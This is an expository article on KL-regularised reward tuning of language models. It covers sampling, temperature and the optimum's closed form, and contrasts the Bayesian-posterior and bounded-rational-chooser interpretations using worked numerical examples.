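# KL-regularised reward tuning and the randomness of language model outputs

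## How language models sample text and how reward tuning changes the odds

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

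After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network) further to make answers with a higher score, called the reward, more likely. The adjusted model is called the reward-tuned model, and the model they started from is its reference model. Developers often also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the procedure is called KL-regularised reward tuning. The distribution that maximises the average reward minus this penalty has a short formula. Economists use nearly the same formula to describe people who often, but not always, pick the better option, and statisticians recognise it as the rule for updating a prior belief on evidence.

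### From logits to a whole answer

The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate the next-token probabilities after "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four tokens. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four would not change them. The odds of "all" against "the" are exp(1.2 − 0.9), or about 1.35 to 1.

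The sampling program divides every logit by the decoding temperature, T, before applying the softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the gaps between logits double, and the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At T = 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At T = 10 the four tokens have probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, and at T = 100 each is close to 0.25. The ranking of the tokens never changes. As T approaches zero, the program ends up choosing the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The same model then always produces the same string from the same preceding text.

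Developers could have this repeatability, but they mostly choose not to because, according to Jurafsky and Martin, greedy text is generic and often repeats itself. Sampling at T = 1 has the opposite problem. The vocabulary contains so many odd, improbable tokens that one of them is occasionally sampled and spoils a sentence. The usual compromise is a temperature somewhat below 1.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed with the earlier tokens already in place. In the textbook's example "all" has probability 0.44 and, once "all" is there, "the" has 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of about 0.34. In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer y,

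π(y) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion, so even a model that gives every token a high probability will rarely write the same long answer twice. Much of this variation is only in wording. A change in substance, such as from complying with a request to refusing it, is a shift from one large group of answers to another, and each group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it.

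The network is a fixed function from text to probabilities, and chance enters only when the sampling program draws from them. Training changes the probabilities but not how the program samples. To explain why a tuned model answers differently on different runs, one therefore has to explain why training left the probability spread over several answers.

Entropy measures that spread:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

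Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the four-token example has an entropy of 1.21 at T = 1 and 0.93 at T = 0.5, against a maximum of log 4, about 1.39.

KL divergence compares two distributions over the same answers:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over samples from the first distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on their order, and in reward tuning the first is π, the model under training, and the second is π0, the reference model. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the divergence in this direction is large when the new model assigns high probability to text that is unlikely under the reference model. An answer that was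 likely under the reference model but is very unlikely under the new one adds almost nothing to the average.

### Where the reward comes from

Jurafsky and Martin divide language model training into three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Instruction tuning continues the same kind of training on examples of instructions with good responses. Reward tuning comes last. Its reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model, but can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reward tuning.

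In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward is itself a trained network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the steps. The instruction-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. From many such pairs the developers fit a reward model, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that raters choose by a softmax over two options:

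P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) )

When two answers differ by one point of reward, the reward model predicts that the higher-scoring answer will be preferred in about 73 per cent of comparisons, which is odds of e (about 2.7) to 1.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, such as a program that compares a final number with the answer key or runs code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the standard objective is the same for human preferences and verifiable rewards, and only the source of the reward differs.

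Three algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the model, scores them, and moves the weights towards the better ones, clipping each update to keep the steps small. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and rates each by how its score compares with the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or a sampling loop. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the penalised objective. The mathematics that follows describes the best distribution under that objective, but a real training run stops somewhere on the way to it.

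### The penalised objective and its optimum

Average reward gives no extra credit for variety among answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if developers sought only the highest average reward, the best distribution would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on the tied answers if there are several. They add that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

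The penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π, π0)

where E[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference model. A large β keeps the tuned model close to π0 and a small β lets the reward outweigh closeness. The idea did not begin with language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to optimal control theory in the 2000s, from which researchers took it over for language models in 2019.

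The optimum takes a few lines of algebra. Define a distribution π* by multiplying the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π0(y) ) + β log Z

Now put this expression in place of r(y) in the objective. The terms in π0 cancel and leave

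J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same whatever π is. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the single best distribution, and its score is β log Z. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the proof needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The reference model has to give every answer some probability, which a softmax over tokens does, and the reward only needs an upper bound. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, and proves uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

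Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and shows what tuning does to the odds:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π0(a) / π0(b) ) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

For a given β, the new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the gap in reward. In RLHF, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the reward model's predicted odds that a rater prefers a to b. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds are the reference model's odds times these predicted odds. At β = 0.25, the predicted odds are first raised to the fourth power, which gives a much stronger preference than the raters expressed.

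Z, by contrast, is infeasible to compute for a real model because it is a sum over every possible text. In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing Z by substituting the expression for r(y) above into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only differences in reward, so Z cancels and the preference data can train the language model directly.

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, draw the further conclusion that at the optimum the quantity r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In principle, anyone with the reward, β and both models' probabilities can test whether a model has reached the optimum by computing this quantity for a few answers and checking whether the values agree.

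Dymetman also proves that, of all distributions with the same average reward, the optimum π* has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Any spread in π* therefore comes partly from the reference model.

### Three answers worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best answer is the one the reference model writes least often. At β = 1 the factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to Z ≈ 2.154. Dividing each product by Z gives the fourth column of the table. At β = 0.25 the factors are 1, about 55 and about 2,981.

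| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |
| Entropy | | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.22 |

At β = 1 the most likely answer is B, although C has the higher reward, because C was much less likely before tuning. The entropy also rises from 0.90 to 1.09, almost the maximum for three answers. The formula therefore doesn't imply that reward tuning must narrow a model's outputs, though people often speak as if it must. Tuning narrows them when β is small compared with the gaps in reward, or when the reward favours what was already likely.

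The two columns differ because the penalty for always giving the same answer depends on β. A model that always gave answer C would earn a reward of 2 at a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.30, from the reference model. At β = 1 its score would be 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, worse than the reference model's 0.50. At β = 0.25 the penalty would be only 0.58, and the score would be 1.42, close to the best possible score of 1.44.

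The case is simpler when the reward is a checker's right-or-wrong verdict. If the reference model answers correctly with probability p, then by the formula in *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) the optimally tuned model answers correctly with probability p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p). A model that is right 10 per cent of the time before tuning would be right 23 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 86 per cent at β = 0.25. All correct answers have the same reward, so their odds relative to one another stay the same as in the reference model.

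In theory, as the penalty weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, with all the variety it had among them. But when β is exactly zero, every distribution over correct answers has the same maximal score, including one that repeats a single solution word for word, so the objective no longer favours keeping that variety.

### Three numbers that share the name "temperature"

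Korbak and colleagues call β a temperature, a term borrowed from physics, where exp(−energy/temperature) is the form of the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The decoding temperature is a different quantity with the same name. In choice models, a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(λ × utility). The rationality parameter λ describes how sharply choices respond to differences in utility, and 1/λ plays the role of a third temperature.

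The KL coefficient β is set during training. It divides the reward of a whole answer, and its effect ends up in the model's weights, where a user cannot adjust it. The temperature T applies during decoding, when it divides the logits of single tokens. Anyone who controls the sampling program can change it between answers. The parameter λ describes behaviour. A researcher estimates it from observed choices, and it need not correspond to any setting inside the chooser.

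The three-answer example shows how β and T differ. If each answer is a single token, sampling from the reference model at T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Lowering T makes answer A more dominant, even though its reward is zero, whereas lowering β made answer C dominant. This is because a lower T concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely, while a lower β gives the reward more weight relative to the reference model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two, one for a temperature on the reference model and one for the tilt towards the reward. The effect of changing T is harder to work out for a tuned model, because its logits already combine the reference model and the reward.

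β and λ are more closely related. Dymetman works out the case where the reference distribution is uniform, with all k answers equally likely. The KL divergence is then log k − H(π), so the penalty becomes a bonus for entropy, and the optimum is exp(r(y)/β) divided by its sum over all k answers. This is the softmax choice rule, with reward as utility and λ = 1/β. A real reference model is far from uniform, so the optimum also contains the factor π0(y), which the plain choice rule lacks.

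The sources differ in notation. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, β multiplies the reward, so a large β means strong tuning. Lambert sometimes uses λ for the KL coefficient, while Dymetman uses it for the inverse of that coefficient.

### How closely training follows the formula

Nobody can sum over all possible answers during training, so developers estimate the KL penalty. In the procedure Lambert describes, the model being trained writes an answer, both models assign a probability to each of its tokens, and the estimate is the difference between the two models' total log-probabilities. He describes the penalty as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. According to *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that raised or lowered the penalty's coefficient, β, by at most 2 per cent at a step to keep the divergence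 near a chosen target, so β depended on the run as well as on the initial settings. Developers have since gone back to small fixed values, such as the 0.05 in the open-instruct training code.

Many RLVR recipes no longer use the KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. Without the penalty, the formula for π* does not give the optimum of the objective. These models can still give different answers to the same prompt, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so variation alone is not evidence that the formula applies.

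For models whose developers used the penalty, the formula predicts which answers should appear and how often. Does the spread of a tuned model's outputs come from the penalty, and if so, what does the spread mean?

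## The view that a tuned model samples from a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues attribute the spread in a tuned model's answers to the reference model. They treat the reference model as a prior, a distribution over answers held before any evidence about what people want. The reward supplies the evidence, and the KL-regularised optimum is the posterior, which is the prior updated on that evidence. On this view, a well-tuned model gives different answers on different runs because more than one answer remains plausible after the update.

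They contrast this with training on the reward alone, where the best distribution keeps only the top-scoring answer or answers. They call this distribution collapse and cite signs of it (less fluent, more repetitive text) in earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. A wider search during training would not prevent it, because the optimum would stay the same even if the training program drew its trial answers uniformly from all possible texts.

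Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best output, but they see reasons to keep the whole distribution. Its probabilities indicate the model's confidence. The most probable output is also often poor, and procedures that draw many answers and compare them can do much better.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. To get a likelihood from a reward, Korbak and colleagues in effect imagine a test that answer y passes with probability exp(r(y)). A probability cannot exceed one, so every reward has to be zero or negative. In their example the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, which makes exp(r(y)) that probability itself. Bayes's rule then gives

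P(y | pass) = π0(y) exp(r(y)) / P(pass)

where P(pass) is the share of the reference model's answers that would pass. The right-hand side is the formula for π* at β = 1.

Subtracting 2 from each reward makes the three answers from the previous section fit this scheme. This changes Z but not π*. Answers A, B and C now have rewards of −2, −1 and 0 and pass with probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Passing A answers make up 8 per cent of everything the reference model writes, passing B answers 11 per cent and passing C answers 10 per cent, for a total of 29 per cent. A, B and C make up 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 of the passing answers, the same shares as in the optimum at β = 1.

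For other values of β, the probability of passing is exp(r(y)/β). At β = 0.25, this is the fourth power of the original probability, as if each answer had to pass four independent tests of the same kind. At β = 0.05, the value in the open-instruct code, each answer would have to pass twenty such tests. This weakens the analogy with ordinary Bayesian inference, where a single observation may be counted only once. In reward tuning, the developers decide how much the evidence counts by setting β.

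*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* accordingly describes the optimum as a generalised Bayes update, or Gibbs posterior, in which exp(r/β) is only a "pseudo-likelihood". The paper also analyses in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The likelihood there is an ordinary one, the probability of the examples under each possible task, and the best prediction averages over the tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The examples determine how far the prediction moves, without a β chosen by a developer.

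The Bayesian reading is more natural when the reward comes from a checker. Subtracting 1 changes the rewards for correct and wrong answers from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1, so correct answers always pass and wrong ones pass with probability exp(−1/β). That probability is 37 per cent at β = 1 and about 2 per cent at β = 0.25. As β shrinks, fewer wrong answers pass, so the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers.

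### Why maximising the objective is approximate inference

When statisticians cannot calculate a posterior, they often use variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. In reward tuning, the family consists of the distributions the network can produce with some setting of its weights.

Korbak and colleagues derive the penalised objective from this method, with β = 1. They start from the log-probability of passing and multiply and divide each term by π(y), the probability under the model in training:

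log P(pass) = log Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)) = log Σ π(y) × [ π0(y) exp(r(y)) / π(y) ]

The last sum is an average over samples from π. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log P(pass) ≥ Σ π(y) log[ π0(y) exp(r(y)) / π(y) ] = E[r] − KL(π, π0)

The expression on the right is the penalised objective. Statisticians call such a bound the evidence lower bound. To find the size of the gap, rearrange Bayes's rule as π0(y) exp(r(y)) = P(pass) π*(y) and substitute it into the sum:

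E[r] − KL(π, π0) = log P(pass) − KL(π, π*)

The term log P(pass) is the same for every π, so raising the objective lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. For any other β, replacing r with r/β and multiplying both sides by β gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*), the identity that the previous section derived by algebra. The penalty in J(π) compares the model in training with the reference model, while KL(π, π*) compares it with the posterior.

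With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, log Z is 0.77. The untuned reference model has a divergence of 0.27 from the posterior, and a model that always gives answer C has a divergence of 1.07. Subtracting these from 0.77 gives scores of 0.50 and −0.30, as before. The model that always gives the highest-reward answer therefore approximates this posterior less well than the untuned model does.

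The identity holds for any reward that is bounded above, even one with arbitrary values. The optimum therefore has the form of a posterior, but whether the reward is evidence about anything depends on where it came from.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of their view is that it splits alignment into two problems. The first is modelling, which means deciding which distribution over answers one wants, and the second is inference, which means finding a way to sample from that distribution, at least approximately.

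Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define a target. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse but can otherwise talk as before. The developers can choose the target π0(y) b(y) / Z, where b(y) is 1 for text without curses and 0 for text with them. Text with curses has zero probability under this target, and all other texts keep their relative odds.

Training the weights is also only one way to reach a target. The simplest alternative is filtering, also called rejection sampling. The reference model writes an answer, a program tests it, and the process repeats until an answer passes. The accepted answers follow the posterior exactly. In the three-answer example, 29 per cent of answers pass at β = 1, so each accepted answer takes 3.4 attempts on average. At β = 0.25 it takes 9.5. Filtering can require too many attempts to be practical. If some answer is exp(30) times as likely under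 the posterior as under the reference model, each accepted answer takes at least ten trillion attempts on average.

Where there is enough compute for filtering, it can distinguish two kinds of failure. If the filtered answers are bad, the target distribution did not match what people wanted. If they are good but the trained model's answers are bad, training did not reach the target distribution.

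Generative distributional control (GDC), introduced by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman in 2021, trains the weights by minimising KL(π*, π), whereas the penalised objective minimises KL(π, π*). KL(π*, π) is an average over samples from the target posterior π*, so it heavily penalises a model for leaving out answers that the target contains. For a model that always gives answer C, KL(π, π*) is 1.07 and KL(π*, π) is infinite. Reinforcement learning cannot express the GDC objective because it maximises an average over the model's own samples. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) concludes that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

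*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* adds a simpler method with the same direction of divergence. The reference model writes a set of answers, and the developers fine-tune on them as on ordinary text, except that each answer counts in proportion to exp(r(y)/β). The reasoning takes two steps. Only one part of KL(π*, π) depends on π, so minimising the divergence means maximising Σ π*(y) log π(y). Substituting the formula for π* turns this into

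(1/Z) Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) log π(y)

and Z, being constant, drops out. What remains is the weighted fine-tuning objective. At β = 1, each sample of answer C would count 7.4 times as much as each sample of answer A.

The paper also reports experiments on Qwen3 models with matched training budgets, in which reward-weighted methods performed about as well as standard baselines. Methods with equally fine-grained learning signals produced nearly identical updates when the starting model covered the good answers well, but diverged when its coverage was poor. This is expected, because reweighting cannot favour an answer that was never sampled. The paper gives a similar explanation for why developers almost always need supervised training first. However, its equivalences concern the target. It explicitly does not claim that practical RLHF algorithms reach π*, and two methods can perform equally well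 without either reaching that posterior.

In his thesis, Korbak applied conditioning during pretraining, before there was a reference model. He tested several ways of using human preferences at this stage and got the best alignment and resistance to adversarial prompts by training the model to imitate internet text conditional on a score for each passage.

### The double-dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-regularised tuning succeeds because it minimises divergence, not because it maximises reward. They point out that reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation leads to degenerate text, whereas divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning, as in GDC, works about as well as the KL-penalised objective.

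They add that treating the procedure as reinforcement learning requires an unusual reward. The penalised objective is an average reward only if the reward for an answer y is r(y) + β log π0(y) − β log π(y), which falls as the model π makes the answer more likely. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward does not depend on the probabilities of the model being trained.

The first half of the argument has not held up as a general claim. Lambert shows curves from a GRPO run on the base model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the checker's reward rose, while the KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape. Clipped updates and a limited number of steps may have kept the model near its starting point, as a defender of the Bayesian view could argue, but they do not make π* the target of training, so the equality with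 a posterior no longer applies. The run also does not refute the worry about collapse, because neither curve measures how varied the answers were.

Korbak and colleagues conclude more from the second half than it supports. GDC does not use reinforcement learning, but its target distribution still includes the preferences. Without them the target would be π0, and matching it would change nothing. The success of GDC therefore shows that developers can do without the reinforcement-learning formalism, but not that the preferences contribute less than the penalty does. And since the penalised objective has the same optimum whether one calls it reward maximisation or inference, measuring a model at that optimum could not help anyone choose between the two names.

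### What the outputs should look like

The Bayesian view makes predictions that other explanations of randomness don't necessarily make. These predictions apply to models that are close to the optimum and sampled at a decoding temperature of 1.

Two answers with equal rewards should keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If the reference model suggests one name for a cat three times as often as another, and raters like both equally, the tuned model should also suggest it three times as often. A tuned model that nearly always gives the first name is not sampling from the posterior.

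An answer with zero probability under the reference model should still have zero probability after tuning, because a Bayesian update cannot raise a prior of zero. This excludes no answers, since a softmax gives every answer some probability. A more useful limit is that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, tuning can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.25 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.05. With the small values of β now in use, an answer that the reference model would almost never write can become common.

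The remaining spread should express uncertainty inherited from the prior, but it is less clear what that uncertainty is about. A model pretrained on the writing of many people may name different novels when asked for the best one because the writers disagreed. It may also give different dates for an obscure battle because its training text contained too little information. The posterior formula treats both kinds of spread alike. After instruction tuning, the reference model's probabilities also reflect which example answers the developers chose.

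Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are often well calibrated, meaning that when they give answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of those answers are right. The formula does not guarantee that reward tuning preserves this calibration. In the checker example from the previous section, the tuned model's split between right and wrong answers depends on β, a coefficient the developers chose.

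The inherited distribution is particularly valuable to anyone who wants a language model to remain a predictor, a system that estimates what text would appear under given conditions and has no aims of its own. The reward can then pick out a condition, such as "this text passes the test", and the optimum is the predictor's distribution given that condition. This argument needs the KL penalty, because without it nothing ties the tuned model to a conditional distribution of the original. Even with the penalty, developers may not know which condition they have selected. High scores for helpful answers fit both "a helpful assistant wrote this" and "someone pretending to be helpful wrote this", and the two could lead to different answers on prompts not seen in training. Someone who wants a decision-maker may see no value in the spread of answers, since the best policy for that purpose would always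 choose the best answer.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also acknowledge that it does not explain why, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model throughout RLHF training.

The formula for π* does contain a square root of this kind. When β is large, the optimum's gain in average reward is about σ²/β and its KL divergence is about σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward among the reference model's answers. Eliminating β gives

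gain ≈ σ √(2 KL)

In the three-answer example, σ is 0.67. The approximation predicts a gain of 0.52 at β = 1, where the true gain is 0.56, and a gain of 1.35 at β = 0.25, where the true gain is 1.44. These figures are for the optima at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured models partway through training. Because π* has the smallest divergence of any distribution with its average reward, the formula limits how much reward a run can gain at a given divergence, but it does not explain why an unfinished run should follow a curve of the same shape.

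## The view that a tuned model is a bounded-rational chooser

The formula for the optimum can also describe a bounded-rational chooser, which sometimes settles for a worse option because finding the best one takes effort. If a tuned model is such a chooser, the reward is its utility, the reference model supplies its default behaviour, and the KL penalty represents the effort of departing from that default. On this view, the model still gives some low-reward answers because making them rarer would have increased the penalty by more than it raised the expected reward, whereas on the Bayesian view those answers remained plausible after the update.

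### How theorists arrived at the softmax rule

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the softmax rule from a single condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are added or removed. For example, a diner who orders fish twice as often as chicken must keep doing so after the restaurant adds pasta. Luce showed that whenever choice probabilities satisfy IIA, one can assign each option a number v so that its probability is proportional to exp(v), as Matějka and McKay recount in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*.

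Random utility theory assumes that a chooser judges the value of each option with some random error and takes the one that looks best. If the errors are independent across options and follow the Gumbel distribution (a skewed curve that statisticians use for the largest of many measurements), the choices follow the softmax rule. The economist Daniel McFadden and the psychologist John Yellott proved in the 1970s that, among models with independent additive errors, only Gumbel errors produce the softmax rule. Matějka and McKay remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why errors should follow this distribution.

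The Gumbel result also applies to a language model's sampling program. Instead of drawing from the softmax probabilities, the program could add independent Gumbel noise to every logit and output the token with the highest total. Each token would have the same probability as before, so one cannot tell from the softmax rule whether a process draws from a distribution or maximises noisy scores.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought noisy choice into game theory. Each player favours strategies with higher expected utility but doesn't always play the best one, and assumes the other players do the same. An equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities consistent with those assumptions. As the noise shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the softmax version approach Nash equilibria, in which everyone plays a best response. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted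 the model to data from laboratory games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the model as replacing sharp best responses with smoothed ones.

Other theorists derived the rule from a cost of processing information. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) lists more than half a dozen fields that have studied the resulting objective, including control theory, reinforcement learning and the thermodynamics of computation. This agreement is weaker evidence for the rule because the derivations often share an assumption, either IIA or a cost measured with Shannon's entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other information costs, the same kind of chooser can match any random utility model with additive noise, not only the softmax.

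### A price for leaving the default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change from default behaviour p0 to final behaviour p. They place three conditions on the cost of narrowing down possibilities. The cost depends only on how probable the target is from the starting point, less probable targets cost more, and the cost of two successive steps is the sum of their costs. Only one kind of function meets all three, a constant times −log(probability). The chooser then maximises

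Σ p(x) U(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p0(x) )

where U is utility and β is the price of one unit of information. With U as the reward and p0 as the reference model, this is the KL-regularised objective term for term, and it has the same optimum. Ortega and Braun call it a free energy, after a quantity in physics, and write β for the inverse of the price, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation. Quantal response is the special case where the default gives every option the same probability.

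On this view, the KL coefficient β is an exchange rate between reward and departure from the reference model. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, moving from the reference model to the optimum raises the average reward by 1.44 and incurs a penalty of 0.51. The same exchange rate applies to individual answers. For tuning to double one answer's probability while leaving another's unchanged, the first answer's reward must exceed the second's by β log 2. This difference is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.035 at β = 0.05.

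*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) illustrates why a model of choice might penalise information with the example of finding the longest straw in a huge, disordered pile. Nobody can measure every straw, so a sensible person picks straws at random until one is long enough. The agent in the paper's model searches by the filtering procedure from the previous section, with its default in place of the reference model. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, this takes 9.46 attempts on average, and the logarithm of 9.46 is 2.247. Of this, 2.024 is the KL divergence from the default, and the other 0.223 is the average shortfall from the highest reward, divided by β. For an agent that searches this way, the KL divergence accounts for most of the search effort on a logarithmic scale.

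Ortega and Braun make a looser claim about an agent that draws a fixed number of options and keeps the best. They prove a bound on the gap between its choice probabilities and a softmax whose inverse temperature equals the number of draws. The bound becomes tight only when both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option, and with few draws the two can differ. In the three-answer example, the better of two draws from the reference model is A 36 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent and C 19 per cent, and no value of β produces those figures.

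Matějka and McKay study a chooser who does not know the payoffs at first and can pay to learn about them. The cost is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the chooser needs to ask. The chooser decides what to ask, how much to ask and which action to take on the answers. The best strategy selects action i with probability

P(i) = P0(i) exp(vᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ P0(j) exp(vⱼ/κ)

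where vᵢ is the true payoff of action i and κ is the price of information. P0(i) is how often the chooser takes action i on average, before learning anything about the case at hand. This has the shape of the KL-regularised optimum, with P0 in the place of the reference model.

The chooser also optimises P0, whereas reward tuning takes the reference model as given. Suppose a commuter can take a train worth 0.5 for certain or one of two buses, each equally likely to be fast and worth 1 or slow and worth 0. If the commuter knows that both buses are always equally fast, the best P0 treats them as one option and gives the train a probability of 50 per cent. If the commuter knows that exactly one bus is fast, the train is never the best option, and the best P0 gives it zero probability. A reference model, by contrast, can give high probability to answers that are never worth giving, because pretraining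 and instruction tuning fitted it to text and example answers, not to the rewards used later.

| | Ortega and Braun | Matějka and McKay | KL-regularised tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Gain from each option | Payoff, unknown at first | Reward |
| Default | Prior behaviour, taken as fixed | Average behaviour, optimised | Reference model, taken as fixed |
| Price of departure | Cost of processing information | Cost of learning about payoffs | KL coefficient, set by developers |
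| When the cost arises | While searching for an option | While learning about payoffs | During training |

Developers sometimes change the default by tuning in rounds and taking the latest checkpoint as the new reference model. Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* proposes a procedure of this sort, which repeatedly filters a model's answers with a lenient test and fine-tunes the model on those that pass. The effective β then depends on the number of rounds. If every round reached its optimum, four rounds at β = 1 would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r) four times, giving the same result as one round at β = 0.25.

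### Pitis's theorem

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the softmax largely for convenience. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out conditions under which an agent ought to use it. Expected utility theory values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, but an agent that maximises utility plus an entropy bonus values its own random choice above that average. Pitis resolves this conflict by applying the usual rule only to events in the environment. A point where the agent chooses an action can be worth more than a lottery with the same odds, because the agent could have acted differently.

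The theorem has four axioms:

1. Preferences over lotteries between fixed plans obey expected utility theory.
2. Preferences are consistent over time, so a plan that is better from the next step onwards is also better now.
3. IIA holds for both choices and values. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values, q. The probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed from the menu.
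4. A better action has a higher probability, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

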